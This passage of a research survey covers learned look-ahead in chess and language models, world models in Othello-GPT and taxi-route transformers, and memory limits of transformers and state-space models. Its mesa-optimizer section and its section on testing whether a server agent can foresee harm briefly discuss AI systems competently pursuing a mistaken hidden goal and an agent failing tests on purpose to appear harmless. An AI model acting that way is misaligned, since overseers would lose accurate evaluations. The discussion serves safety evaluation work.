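Unlike the DRC, Leela's chess network has no loop and keeps no hidden state between moves, so it must do all its looking ahead in one pass. Jenner and colleagues, who found the future-move representations described earlier, also traced how the network uses them. One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the square of the player's following move back to the square of the immediate move. Setting that connection to zero changes only one of about 1.5 million attention values, but in a tenth of the puzzles it lowered the odds of the correct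 move by at least as much as a drop from 50% to 18%.

Other heads follow the movement patterns of particular pieces. For example, if the player's next move would put a rook on h4, "rook heads" seem to compute the rook's possible moves from there. Blocking them had an equally large effect in 60% of the puzzles.

These experiments followed only the best line of play and did not test whether the network compares that line with others, so they are evidence of look-ahead but not of search. The puzzles were also unusual. In 83% of them, compared with 47% of the original collection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the remaining puzzles.

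Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, address more directly whether the network compares moves. They replaced the attention layers and MLPs of a newer Leela network with sparse substitutes that are easier to interpret, then traced which features supported each candidate move. The pathways for different moves ran largely in parallel. This would be expected if the network examines several options at once, but the output format also encourages it, because the network scores every move separately.

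In one position, White could give checkmate immediately by capturing on h7 with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of 28.8%, below the 35.8% it gave a pawn capture. Lin and colleagues traced the low probability to features that gave too much weight to defensive concerns around a pawn on g2. The complete Leela engine would detect the checkmate as soon as its search tried the move, because the rules end the game there. A network that has learned to look ahead is not guaranteed to detect a checkmate, even one move ahead.

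### Planning a rhyme

Looking ahead can help a language model write rhyming verse, since a line that ignores the coming rhyme may leave no sensible way to reach it. In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they injected a feature for an unrelated word into 25 poems, the line ended in that word 70% of the time.

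The change in the middle of the line is the most important part of this result, because it suggests that the model had chosen "like a starving" to prepare for "rabbit". But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) add in *What's the plan?* that outsiders cannot reproduce the work because the model's weights are private.

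Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for planning. The model must have a representation of a later word that causes it to write that word (forward planning), and the same representation must also shape the words leading up to that word (backward planning). They tested five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose "an" before it can write "accountant". The largest model chose "an" correctly in more than 80% of such cases, while the smallest always chose "a". Suppressing the features for "accountant" made "an" less likely, and strengthening them helped models that had chosen wrongly.

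Rhymes required planning further ahead, and the results were mostly negative. The largest model rhymed about 60% of the time, and the researchers could steer it to a new rhyme in about 40% of cases. They then removed the last word from both the steered and the original lines, and had the model finish them while still steering it. The model was equally likely to produce the new rhyme in both cases, so the earlier words in the steered lines did little to set it up. In a small minority of couplets, the researchers did find features that set up a short phrase, such as "in the night".

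Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion after testing 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights, namely that implicit planning is universal in models of this size. They changed the activations of one token at the end of a couplet's first line. Gemma2 9B had followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards words like "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The researchers also removed the first line and the last word of the second, and had each model supply the missing word. Every model produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, which suggests that the rest of the second line made that rhyme more likely.

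The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. A line can beat chance in the second test even if only the last few words before the rhyme prepare for it. In Gemma2 9B, the two attention heads that carry the rhyme mattered mainly towards the end of the line. Both sets of results fit models that usually arrange a short phrase, rather than a whole line, around the rhyme.

A third study shows that a probe alone would have been misleading here. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) decoded the coming rhyme from activations at the line break in the largest models of three families. They then replaced those activations with ones from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B this switched the rhyme in up to 63% of completions, though they tested only five pairs of poems. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B it had almost no effect. Those two models changed their rhyme only when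 the researchers altered the activations of the last word of the first line. Altering those activations is nearly the same as changing the word in the prompt, and a model that did not plan its rhyme in advance would respond the same way.

### Can a model plan with fixed computation per token?

Some sceptics think such experiments must have another explanation. Maar and colleagues cite the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati. In 2024, he and his colleagues argued that a system that takes "constant time to produce the next token" cannot reason in a principled way on its own. They reasoned that planning problems differ enormously in difficulty, so a system that spends the same effort on every token cannot be solving them.

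This claim is provably true if it is about solving *every* planning problem. Deciding whether a Sokoban level has a solution is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input. Under the conditions given earlier, a fixed-depth transformer can solve in one pass only problems that need far less memory, and mathematicians proved in the 1960s that computers with much less memory can't solve some problems that computers with more memory can. So no such transformer can correctly decide in a single pass whether levels of every size are solvable. Unlike the result about the five cups, this one doesn't depend on an unproven conjecture.

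But a fixed computation budget does not mean that a system cannot plan at all. AlphaZero with 400 simulations per move also has a fixed budget, and it plans by design. Neither AlphaZero nor a person playing under a time limit can solve every chess position. A fixed budget, such as the DRC's nine layer applications per move, limits how many continuations a system can examine and how far it can follow them.

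The limit has practical effects. *Thinking into the Future* (2026) trained transformers to work through several unwritten steps before outputting a token. If the first empty cell of a Sudoku could hold 1 or 3, but a later cell in the same row can only hold 3, the model has to look at the later cell before filling in the first. On full 9 × 9 puzzles, these models reached 35% accuracy, compared with 15% for standard models. The training method changed along with the amount of computation, so the extra steps may not account for the whole gain.

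A system can also get around a limit on computation per step by taking more steps. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues noticed that their Sokoban agent sometimes walked in circles before making an irreversible push. During these detours, its decoded plan changed 60% faster than at other times. Nobody had programmed the detours, and the agent received a small penalty for each one, but they gave it more time to plan. A language model can do the same by writing more tokens, so the argument from constant time applies at most to what the model does before writing its first token.

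Training may matter more than the budget. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary pretraining does little to encourage planning, because it always supplies the correct earlier words. A model that fails to prepare for "accountant" still sees "an" in the training text and can carry on from there. In reinforcement learning, the model has to continue from its own mistakes. If this is right, reasoning models trained heavily with reinforcement learning should plan further ahead than the open models in these studies, none of which had more than 70 billion weights.

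### When a trained network is itself an optimizer

Safety researchers had a theoretical reason to care about learned planning before anyone had found it. In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues asked when training, itself a search for good weights, might produce a network that runs its own search. They called such a network a mesa-optimizer. It searches through possible actions or plans for ones that score well on an internally represented objective, which may differ from the one that training rewarded.

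Suppose a warehouse robot is rewarded during training for delivering boxes to the loading bay, which is by the north wall in every training warehouse. In a new warehouse with the bay in the south, a robot that has only memorised movements will probably blunder about, but one that has learned to plan routes to the north wall will get around unfamiliar obstacles and deliver every box to the wrong place. Planning makes a mistaken goal more dangerous, because the system pursues it competently in situations its training never covered.

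The design does not reveal which robot one has. AlphaZero's code contains its search routine, but the DRC's code shows no sign of planning, and experiments on its weights leave unclear whether it meets Hubinger's definition of an optimizer. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues found no internal score for plans, which a strict reading of that definition requires. The network's goal seems to lie in how it builds routes, since it extends them backwards from the targets. This difference may not matter much for safety. A robot that built all its routes backwards from the north wall would be just as competent at the wrong task, whether or not it scored them.

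Behavioural tests can expose the robot's mistake if someone thinks of moving the loading bay. Interpretability could help when nobody does, but the methods that worked for Sokoban relied on knowing what a plan would look like and where on the grid to find it. A hidden goal in a language model may have no such form. Hanna and Ameisen note that their method traces the causes of a single word, such as "an", whereas a hidden goal might influence a whole conversation without producing any one revealing word. They propose tracing the causes of broader actions, such as a refusal or a particular suggestion. This would first require finding the activations that correspond to the action.

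## World models: a named component, a decoded state or a proven consequence

A system that plans has to predict where its actions would lead, and researchers call whatever makes those predictions a world model. They also use the term more loosely. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), it has covered predictors of how an environment changes, video generators, learned simulators, and models that predict observations and actions together. In disputes about what an AI system has learned, people usually mean one of three things:

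- The system tracks the current state of its environment in its activations.
- It contains rules for how states change, including how the changes depend on actions.
- It consults those rules when it chooses, by predicting what its options would lead to.

### A thermostat, a map and a board game

An old thermostat contains a metal strip that bends as the room warms and cuts off the heater at a set temperature. The strip tracks one part of the room's state, its temperature. But nothing in the thermostat corresponds to how warm the room would be after another ten minutes of heating, so it has no rules for how that temperature changes.

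Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) argue in *General agents contain world models* that the good regulator theorem of 1970 shows only that, under strong assumptions, a controller that keeps its environment as predictable as possible must respond to each state in a fixed way. A controller that does the same thing in every state also meets that condition, so they object to the theorem being used, as it sometimes is, as proof that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it.

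A printed street map, by contrast, contains a rule of change, since it shows which intersection a driver reaches by going north from any other, but it does not track where anyone is. A driver can use the map to compare routes, but the map cannot choose one by itself.

Othello-GPT, a network that predicts moves in the board game Othello, is a harder case. Two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. The network receives only the list of moves so far. The experiments described below show that it tracks the board and applies at least part of the colour-changing rule to moves already made. They do not show that it tries out future moves and compares the results, which is unnecessary for a network that learned to predict legal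 moves rather than to win.

| System | Tracks the current state | Contains rules of change | Consults them when choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | yes | no | no |
| Printed map | no | yes | only with a driver |
| Othello-GPT | yes | at least some | not shown |

### A component that learns to predict

Some designs include a part trained to predict, such as MuZero's learned substitute for the rules of a game. Dreamer, a family of agents that first appeared in 2019, compresses images into vectors and learns to predict the next vector from the current one and an action. It then trains the part that chooses actions on sequences the predictor generates. Yuan and Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, note that this approach has worked across diverse control tasks. When Dreamer acts, it picks each action directly from its current vector, without using its world model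 to look ahead. Its predecessor PlaNet also had a world model, and used it to compare sequences of actions before each choice.

Joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs, also predict vectors instead of pixels. I-JEPA receives part of an image and predicts the vectors that another network computes for the hidden regions, and V-JEPA does something similar for video. They therefore don't have to predict irrelevant details, such as the position of every leaf on a tree. But a low prediction error is hard to interpret, because a network that gave every image the same vector would have no error. Developers take measures to prevent this, but a low error still doesn't show which facts about the world the vectors contain. Neither model takes an action as input, so neither predicts what an action would cause.

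Only a test can show what such a component has learned. *Orbit-Planner* (2026) describes a world model for a satellite that has to avoid obstacles. The researchers had the model predict up to 50 steps ahead from recorded actions, and trained a probe to turn the predicted vectors into physical quantities. The probe recovered position, velocity and remaining fuel with low error, and rotation somewhat less well. The error was much larger when the predicted period included a collision. The paper treats this difference as indirect evidence that the model learned the effects of actions instead of replaying recorded outcomes. But the predictions were also least accurate for collisions, which are what the satellite most needs to predict.

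### The board inside Othello-GPT

Kenneth Li and colleagues introduced Othello-GPT in *Emergent World Representations* (2022) to find out whether a transformer would learn to represent a board it never sees. The model has eight layers and about 25 million weights, but no component called a world model. Its best-known version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves.

Li and colleagues trained a separate probe for each square to read whether it was black, white or empty. Small neural networks worked well as probes, but linear probes did badly. They then edited the model's activations to match a different board, and its predicted moves changed accordingly. This was evidence that the model used the information, although the need for flexible probes suggested that the probes might be computing part of the board themselves.

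Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg largely removed this suspicion in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). Instead of labelling each disc black or white, they labelled it "mine" or "yours" from the perspective of the player about to move. With these labels, linear probes were highly accurate by the fourth layer, and simple linear edits changed the predicted moves. The old labels had obscured this simple encoding because a disc is black if it is "mine" and Black is to move, or if it is "yours" and White is to move. A linear probe cannot compute this combination, just as it cannot compute XOR.

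Later studies found the board state in other networks. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) shows that a linear probe can read it even from a one-layer transformer, and *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reports evidence for it in seven kinds of language model, including Mistral and Qwen2.5.

The evidence on whether the network has learned how moves change the board is more mixed. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes 2024 work by Jennifer Lin and others, who found a neuron that fires after a trapping move and updates the model's representation of the trapped discs. But they concluded that the network as a whole had learned a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of narrow rules. This is a serious objection to the claim that the network has learned the game's rules in general form. It matters less for the claim that the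 network tracks the board, because many narrow rules together can compute the board's state correctly.

Cao and colleagues also measured how well the network follows the rules. The total probability it gives to illegal moves stays low for most of the game and rises to 7.1% near the end. Linear probes on its activations could distinguish legal from illegal moves. A simpler detector, which needs no labelled examples, measures how far the activations shift from one move to the next. Given one legal and one illegal move, it picked out the illegal one about 68% of the time. These results are correlations, and Cao and colleagues leave interventions for later work.

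### A model recovered from choices

Reading a board from activations requires access to them. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer who sees only an agent's choices can sometimes recover a model of its environment. They make the following assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, every state can lead to every other through some series of actions, and the probabilities of what follows an action never change.
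- The agent sees the whole state, has at least two actions available, and does not choose at random.
- The agent accepts any goal that consists of up to *n* subgoals in sequence, or of a choice between such sequences. Its chance of success is always at least 1 − *δ* times that of the best possible agent.

Let *P* be the true probability that an action in one state leads to a particular next state. The agent's choices then determine an estimate *P̂* with an error of at most

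|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) )

Suppose a robot's push opens a sticky door with probability 0.7, and the door closes again after each push. An observer who has never seen the door offers the robot two ways to succeed. It can press button A and then open the door *at most k* times in ten pushes, or press button B and then open it *more than k* times. For *k* = 6, the chance of at most six openings is 35%, so a competent robot presses B. For *k* = 7, the chance of at most seven is 62%, so it presses A. The observer raises *k* until the robot switches from B to A, and estimates the probability that a push opens the door as (7 − ½)/10 = 0.65.

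The ten pushes make a goal with 21 subgoals. If the robot's failure rate *δ* is 0.1, the formula guarantees an error of at most about 0.15. With a thousand pushes, the limit falls to about 0.015.

This result concerns the rules for how the environment changes. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show that the agent uses those rules. A vast lookup table like Block's, with the right action for every history and goal, would also satisfy the theorem without making any predictions.

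The theorem also has an exception for agents whose goals all concern the next state. Such an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to work, so an observer can't recover the probabilities from its choices. For example, the best choice is the same whether two actions both work 90% of the time or both work 10% of the time.

Rare events are a more practical weakness. Suppose an action causes an accident once in 10,000 tries. In a thousand tries, no accident will happen about 90% of the time, so a competent agent would make the same choices in the button test as if accidents were impossible. An agent can be good at very long tasks without knowing about such a risk.

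Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. As the agents gained experience and the goals grew longer, the average error of the recovered probabilities fell from 0.17 to 0.03, even though every agent failed completely at some goals. However, these agents already planned with an explicit learned model. The experiment therefore tests the extraction method and does not show that an agent without an explicit model would learn one.

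In 2026, two papers changed the theorem's assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that choose partly at random. For agents that choose partly at random, the failure rate has to be below one half, because a robot that tossed a coin to choose between the buttons would still succeed at least half as often as the best robot, and we could learn nothing about the door from its choices.

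*World Models in Pieces* (2026) holds that no agent can be competent at everything in a large world, so it certifies only the individual transitions for which the agent's behaviour provides enough evidence. This is closer to what an evaluator of a real system could do, because nobody can test every goal. The evaluator would also need to know that the system was trying to achieve the goals it was given.

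### Valid turns and an incoherent map

Success at a familiar task is much weaker evidence of a world model than the competence Richens and colleagues assume. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game like Connect Four on a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs until the grid is full. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, although it keeps no record of the board.

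Vafa and colleagues therefore designed stricter tests. Two routes that lead to the same place should allow the same continuations, and two that lead to different places should differ in at least one. They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The training routes were shortest paths, shortest paths under varying traffic, or random walks.

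| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Same continuations after two routes to one place | Differences between places recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | almost 100% | 10% | 20% |
| Shortest paths, varying traffic | almost 100% | 5% | 24% |
| Random walks | almost 100% | 50% | 100% |

The model that learned from shortest paths found the shortest route 97% of the time. But when the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with the legal turn it had ranked lowest, only 66% of its routes remained valid. When they replaced 10%, only 6% did. The random-walk model was much more robust, with 51% of its routes valid even when they replaced three quarters of its turns. Yet when they reconstructed a street map from its routes, the map contained streets that ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets.

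Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas replied in *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) that the random-walk model has a good map but sometimes loses track of its position on it. They could reliably decode 99.6% of the intersections from its activations. They edited the activations to move the taxi's represented position to another intersection, one turn from its destination. In 93% of 200 trials, the model chose the turn that was correct from the new position, compared with 8% when they used random intersections. A separate "compass" represented the direction of the destination. When they removed it, the model still made legal turns but had difficulty reaching distant destinations.

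Beckmann and colleagues traced the illegal turns to superposition. The model packs thousands of intersections into a small part of its activation space. On long rides that are still far from their destination, the signal for the true position weakens, so signals for other intersections interfere with it. Strengthening the correct signal raised the share of rides without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the score for treating two routes to the same place as equivalent from 52% to 69%. Interference therefore explains part of the incoherence, but perhaps not all of it.

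This reply does not apply to the model that learned from shortest paths. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably decode only 12.7% of its intersections, and a probe for the streets that connect them was right 23.5% of the time, compared with 89.2% for the random-walk model. Vafa and colleagues seem to have been right that this model lacks a faithful map. The behavioural tests revealed problems in both models, but researchers had to examine the activations to distinguish a bad map from a good map that the model uses unreliably.

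The training task also matters. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trained transformers on the taxi rides to predict both the next turn and their own next internal state. The resulting model allowed the same continuations after two routes to the same place 71% of the time, more often than any other method in the comparison.

Othello shows a similar dependence on data. A version of Othello-GPT trained on random games did well on Vafa and colleagues' tests. One trained on championship games usually treated two openings differently even when they led to the same board, and it broke down as soon as the researchers introduced unexpected legal moves. In a follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained Othello models further to output the whole board. The boards often contained mistakes that left the legal moves unchanged,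 so the models seemed to have learned just enough about the board to predict the next move. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) attributes this tendency to the part of the training signal that directly rewards features useful for predicting the next token.

### Kepler, Newton and a spring

The follow-up also tested whether a network that predicts orbits has learned Newton's law of gravitation. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the force between a planet and its sun, which according to Newton is

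*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses, *r* is the distance and *G* is a constant. A program searched for the formula that best fitted the network's predictions. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was close to Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁)) and did not depend on distance at all. When they gave a model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered the correct law.

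This is strong evidence that the network did not apply Newton's law to a new task, but weaker evidence about how it predicts orbits, because a network could compute something in one task and fail to reuse it in another. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the input format contributed to this failure. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own random vector, so the vectors for neighbouring positions were initially unrelated.

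Liu and colleagues used exact coordinates and a simplified set of orbits, and added noise to the inputs during training. What the network learned then depended on how many past positions it could attend to. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well. With only two positions, *r*₁ and *r*₂, the reverse was true. In that case the network has little choice, since for a short time step Δ*t*

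next position ≈ 2*r*₂ − *r*₁ + *a*(Δ*t*)²

and the acceleration *a* is proportional to the force. With a longer history, the network can fit an ellipse and continue along it, as Kepler did before Newton. This method also gave *better* long-range predictions, so the network had no reason to learn the force. The evidence comes from probes alone, and Liu and colleagues did not test whether the networks use these quantities.

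Sometimes no learner could work out the law from the data. Yuan and Liu compare gravity with a spring-like force that grows in proportion to distance. If the two are equally strong at a distance of 1, an object can circle the centre at that distance in the same way under either, so even a perfect recording of the orbit would not show which force is acting. But if the object is released from rest at a distance of 2, its initial acceleration is ¼ under gravity and 2 under the spring-like force. A network trained only on the circular orbit would have to guess which acceleration is correct.

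### Claims that a system cannot foresee harm

Suppose an AI agent manages a company's servers, and deleting an old log file would disable a security alarm. Someone who argues that the agent cannot foresee this is denying that it has a rule for how deleting the file would change the alarm's state. Showing that the agent tracks whether the alarm is on would not refute them, since a thermostat tracks temperature without predicting anything. They also can't support their claim by pointing out that the agent's design has no component called a world model, because Othello-GPT has no such component either, yet the state of the board can be decoded from its activations.

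A better test is based on Richens and colleagues' buttons. In a copy of the system, an evaluator can ask the agent in some trials to disable the alarm, and in others to free up disk space while keeping the alarm on. If, across many variations, the agent deletes the file in the first case and keeps it in the second, it has the relevant information. A failure is harder to interpret. *World Models in Pieces* notes that poor performance may come from bad planning instead of a bad model, and an agent could also fail on purpose to appear harmless.

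The best argument that an agent cannot foresee an effect is that nothing in its training or current input could have revealed it, as with the object that has only ever moved in a circle. This argument rarely applies to a language model trained on a large part of the internet, including manuals for server software. It is more plausible for facts specific to one company, until the agent opens the file that contains them. Broad competence at long tasks is also evidence that an agent can foresee effects, although the theorem is compatible with ignorance of rare ones.

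Investigators need stronger evidence to accuse the agent of deleting the file *because* it foresaw the effect, since they must show that it used its prediction when deciding. They would have to intervene on the activations that represent the alarm going off-line and see whether the agent still chose to delete the file. A developer who only wants to prevent the deletion doesn't need to settle this, because the alarm stops working whether or not the agent predicted it.

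## Memory: where information can be kept and what is kept there

An agent that has read which log file feeds an alarm can use this fact later only if some part of the system still holds it. Memory here means anything that lets earlier input affect later output. A system's design determines more about its memory than about its planning or world models, because information has to be stored somewhere, and the code shows every place where the system can write and read it.

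### Five places to keep information

*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) divides a network's memory into its weights, which are the same for every input, and its activations, which depend on the input. Deployed systems often add files or databases, and some also change their weights during use.

| Store | How long it lasts | Who can read it | What limits its size |
|---|---|---|---|
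| Weights | until the developer changes the model | researchers with access, with difficulty | the number of weights |
| KV cache | usually one conversation | whoever runs the model, but only as vectors | the maximum input length |
| Fixed-size recurrent state | usually one conversation | whoever runs the model, but only as vectors | the design, whatever the length of the text |
| Files and databases | until someone deletes them | anyone with permission, if they contain text | disk space |
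| Weight updates during use | until later updates overwrite them or someone resets them | researchers with access, with difficulty | the number of weights that can change |

### Counting bits

Suppose a recurrent network reads a string of random tokens and then has to repeat it. Once it has read the last token, everything it writes depends on its state. A state of *b* bits can take at most 2^*b* values, so the network can produce at most 2^*b* different answers (if it always picks the most likely token). With a vocabulary of *D* tokens there are *D*^*L* strings of length *L*, and therefore

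share of strings copied correctly ≤ 2^*b* / *D*^*L*

For example, a state of 10 bits has 1,024 values, while 12 coin tosses have 4,096 possible sequences, so the network can repeat at most a quarter of them. Jelassi and colleagues consider a more realistic state of 1,000 numbers with 32 bits each, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Each random token carries about 15.6 bits, so the state's 32,000 bits can hold 2,050 tokens. If the strings are 2,051 tokens long, the network can copy at most about one in 40,000 of them.

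This limit holds for any setting of the weights and any amount of computation, because the weights were fixed before the string was drawn. Unlike the result about the five cups, it does not depend on an unproven conjecture, and it gives a number for a particular model. But it requires that the string be random, since predictable text carries fewer bits per token, and that the network cannot access the string again.

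A transformer avoids the limit because its KV cache grows with the text. Jelassi and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer can copy long random strings by finding where the last few tokens occurred earlier and outputting the token that followed them. Their trained transformers seem to have learned a similar method, since their accuracy dropped when a run of five or more tokens occurred twice in the string.

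The growing cache takes up a lot of memory, so some systems limit its size. *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) describes methods that score tokens by importance and keep only the entries for the *K* highest-scoring ones. If *K* is fixed, the cache holds a fixed number of bits, so the counting argument applies to the transformer too. Anyone using the argument therefore has to know how the system manages its cache as well as what kind of layers it has.

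### Room that a model does not use

A model may have enough memory to store a text and still fail to store it. Jelassi and colleagues compared transformers with Mamba, a state-space model, which is a recurrent network that updates its state by a linear formula. Both had about 160 million weights. The transformers learned to copy strings of up to 300 letters from about a hundredth as many examples as Mamba needed. In another test, the models trained on strings of up to 50 letters until they copied them perfectly, then received longer ones. Mamba's accuracy fell to zero almost as soon as the strings exceeded 50 letters, while the transformers' accuracy declined gradually. A lack of memory cannot explain Mamba's failure, since a hundred random letters carry about 470 bits, which would fit in fifteen 32-bit numbers, far fewer than Mamba's state contains.

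The difference also appeared in language models trained on ordinary text. Jelassi and colleagues gave Mamba models and a family of transformers called Pythia a made-up phone book and asked for one person's number. With 70 or more entries, the smallest transformer, with 410 million weights, did better than the largest Mamba, with 2.8 billion. Yet Mamba models are generally slightly better than Pythia models of the same size at predicting text, so a model can have a good average score and still be poor at recalling details.

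Mamba did much better when the question came before the text it had to search. In one lookup task, the models received a short sequence of letters and had to find it in a longer string and report what followed. The state-space models did poorly on strings longer than those they had trained on when the short sequence came after the string, but they were perfect at every length tested when it came first, because they could ignore everything that did not match. An evaluator who always put the question before the document might conclude that the two designs have equally good memories.

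### Keeping a state up to date

Recording which of five cups hides a ball takes less than three bits, so a model that loses track of the ball has not run out of room. The difficulty lies in updating the record. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, examined Mamba and an earlier state-space model, S4. Leaving out some details, both update their state *h* with each input *x* by computing

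new *h* = *A* *h* + *B* *x*

In S4, the table *A* is the same at every step. In Mamba, *A* varies with the input but only multiplies each entry of the state by its own number, so it cannot exchange two entries, as swapping two cups would require. Either restriction lets a constant-depth circuit combine any number of updates. Merrill and colleagues use this to prove that S4 and Mamba models with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰, the same limit that applies to a single forward pass of a transformer. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, neither model can track the cups for every number of swaps.

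The title of Merrill and colleagues' paper slightly overstates the case, because the state does carry information from token to token. But a recurrent model can't necessarily track everything that fits in its state. Merrill and colleagues trained several designs to combine rearrangements of five objects, the task described earlier. An ordinary recurrent network, which applies a non-linear function at every update, needed only one layer, however long the sequence. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences grew. When the researchers changed S4 so that each input could select a whole new table *A*, it also needed only one layer.

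A problem's notation can determine how hard it is. Merrill and colleagues prove that tracking a chessboard is as hard as tracking the cups if the notation gives only the starting and final squares of each move, as in "a8 to a7". Standard notation also names the piece, which may make the task easier.

Newer designs are meant to remove the limit. *M²RNN* (2026) returns to non-linear updates, and Gated DeltaNet can swap entries if its designers allow the wider range of *β*. But a suitable design doesn't guarantee that a trained model will succeed. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* proves that an idealised transformer can handle repeated changes such as *x* = *x* + 5 at any length, provided the values wrap around at some maximum. The frontier models it tested still failed on long sequences of such changes, as they did on swaps.

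### What a model puts in its cache

Two networks with the same design have equally large caches but can store different things in them. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) examines whether a transformer computes things at one token solely because they will be useful at later ones, which the paper calls "pre-caching". The alternative, "breadcrumbs", is that the computations most useful for predicting the next token also happen to help later.

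Ordinary training encourages pre-caching because it adjusts the computation at each token to reduce errors at later tokens as well. Wu and colleagues removed the influence of later errors in what they call myopic training, which adjusts the computation at each token only to reduce the error at that token. The network could still read its earlier activations, but training no longer encouraged it to prepare them for later use.

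The first experiment used a task that rewards preparation. The network reads a series of random numbers. Usually it has to repeat the current number, but sometimes it has to apply a sine function to each of the previous ten and add the results. A small network can't easily compute ten sines at once, but it can easily compute one at each step in case the sum is required later. When the sum was required 30% of the time, the ordinary network's error was 0.003 and the myopic network's was 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 for always answering zero. The ordinary network still prepared the sines when the sum was required only 1% of the time, although about 90% of them then went unused.

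Preparation mattered much less in ordinary language. Wu and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2 with 124 million weights and measured their prediction error.

| Version of GPT-2 | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier tokens | 5.33 |

Access to earlier tokens reduced the error by 2.05, and the myopic version lost only 0.12 of that reduction, or about 6%. Most of what this small model used from its cache was therefore breadcrumbs. The gap between the two versions grew with size in models of up to 2.8 billion weights, so frontier models may do considerably more pre-caching, but they are far larger than any model tested. The experiments also don't identify what information a model prepares. Identifying it requires the probes and interventions described earlier.

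*KV-PRM* (2026) argues that, if networks represent concepts as directions, the cache can carry far more information per position than text. The advantage grows roughly with the width of the vectors divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. This claim concerns capacity, since a cache is computed from the text and weights and adds no facts to them. But the entries for one passage can contain information from earlier passages, which matters if the system keeps those entries and discards the rest.

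Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Log-Augmented Generation* with Llama-3.1-8B, an open model. The model first worked through 70% of the questions in each of four sets, often taking several rounds per question, and the system stored a record from each attempt. For each new question, it retrieved the three most relevant records. The model's weights never changed. The table shows the percentage of new questions answered correctly. Musique and 2WikiMultiHop require combining facts from several documents, while GPQA and MMLU-Pro consist largely of science and mathematics questions.

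| Stored from earlier questions | Musique | 2WikiMultiHop | GPQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.0 | 51.6 | 18.5 | 41.3 |
| Text of all rounds | 27.8 | 56.9 | 17.0 | 39.7 |
| Text of the last round | 30.7 | 55.0 | 18.5 | 42.0 |
| Cache of the last round, computed from that round alone | 28.7 | 48.3 | 19.3 | 40.7 |
| Cache of the last round, computed with earlier rounds in view | 32.2 | 55.2 | 30.4 | 42.3 |

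The last two rows are the most informative because their stored entries belong to the same words. The version computed with access to the earlier rounds did better on all four sets, so its entries evidently carried useful information beyond the words themselves. The size of the benefit is uncertain. The large gain on GPQA comes from only about 135 questions, and on GPQA questions the system had already worked through, storing the cache raised the score by just 2.2 points over storing nothing. On 2WikiMultiHop, the full text worked better than either cache in the table.

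### "No memory between sessions"

Suppose a company says that its assistant has no memory between sessions. If the weights stay fixed, the cache starts empty and the system writes nothing that a later session can read, the claim is true, and nobody has to test the trained model to establish it. Common additions to a deployed system make it false:

- *Notes.* The assistant writes a summary to a file, and the program puts the file into the next prompt.
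- *Retrieval.* The program searches old conversations and adds the closest matches to the prompt. The database can be far larger than anything the model could read at once, so what the assistant recalls depends on the search.
- *Stored caches.* The program inserts cache entries from earlier work, as in the experiment by Chen and colleagues.
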